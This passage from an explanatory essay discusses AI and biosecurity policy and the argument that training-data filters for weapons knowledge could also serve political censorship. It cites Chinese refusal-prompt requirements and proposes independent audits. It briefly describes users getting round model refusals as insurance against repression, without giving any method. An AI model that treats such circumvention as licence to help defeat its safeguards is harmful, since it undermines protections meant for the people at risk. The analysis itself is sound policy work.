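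Nobody has compared that drawback with the benefit in the same units. EleutherAI acknowledges that developers need precise boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable answers, and that drawing them usually leaves grey areas attackers can exploit. It avoided this problem in its own study by using a test score as the target, but a developer with real users would have to draw the boundaries.

CSET also warns that the focus on AI could draw attention away from basic gaps in biosecurity, and Manheim thinks the vast majority of useful precautions have nothing to do with AI. When Transformer published its article in early 2026, American law did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and the federal health department had lost nearly a quarter of its staff. Peppin and colleagues found that AI safety researchers seldom cited the established literature on managing biological risks,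 so some of them may not have known what had already been tried.

Concentrating on one threat can lead people to overlook another. CTC Sentinel notes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised senior American officials who had received repeated warnings about al-Qaeda but were preoccupied with threats from states. The incidents that disrupted AI companies in 2026 involved hacking, although it would be hard to prove that the earlier emphasis on biology left the companies less prepared.

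Attention to AI can also help other precautions. Anthropic used its explanation of the biological risk to support stronger DNA screening, which the American government's AI Action Plan also recommends. A frightening story about a chatbot may win political support for dull measures that biosecurity specialists have wanted for years. But companies and legislators might address the risk from chatbots and then neglect those other measures.

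### Filtering as a tool of censorship

Ball and Hackemann object that the methods developers use to make models safe are dual-use. Whoever controls a filter decides what it removes, whether that is virology or the history of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann consider filtering the hardest of the main methods to misuse, because it requires control of the training process and a great deal of computing power. They also consider its effects the most fundamental, because the model never learns the missing material.

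The main evidence cited is a 2024 *Financial Times* article, which reported that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information before training and build lists of forbidden keywords. China's internet regulator also reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

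A training corpus can have political gaps that its developer did not choose and may not know about. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, apparently because state control had shaped the text available in that language.

None of this shows that research on filtering weapons information has helped a censor. Chinese companies were filtering political material by 2024, a year before the main experiments on filtering biological knowledge from text. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that governments also have cruder options, such as banning foreign models. Still, better classifiers can remove ideas as well as keywords, and as they become more accurate, a censor loses less ordinary text.

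Filtering is attractive for weapons because no trick can make a model recall something it never learned. The same property would be worrying if a repressive government used filtering to hide an event. Users can sometimes get round a model's refusal to discuss a subject, and Ball and Hackemann describe a view that such tricks are a kind of insurance for people living under repression. The tricks would not work if the event had been filtered out of the training data, although a user who already had a text about it could paste it into the prompt.

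Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, because without it criminals and terrorists could use models more easily. They also discuss a libertarian argument that adults should be free to request any information they like. That argument is weakest for weapons, because many of the people at risk did not request the information.

They recommend letting independent auditors examine training methods and data, and developing standard tests for suppressed information. Weapons filters complicate such audits because a government that wanted to hide political censorship could give the same reason for secrecy as a developer that withholds documents about pathogens. Ball and Hackemann warn that the definition of harmful content could expand under the pretext of national security. Auditors with confidential access to a random sample of the removed documents could check for this without publishing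 any of them, as long as neither the developer nor the government chose the auditors or the sample.
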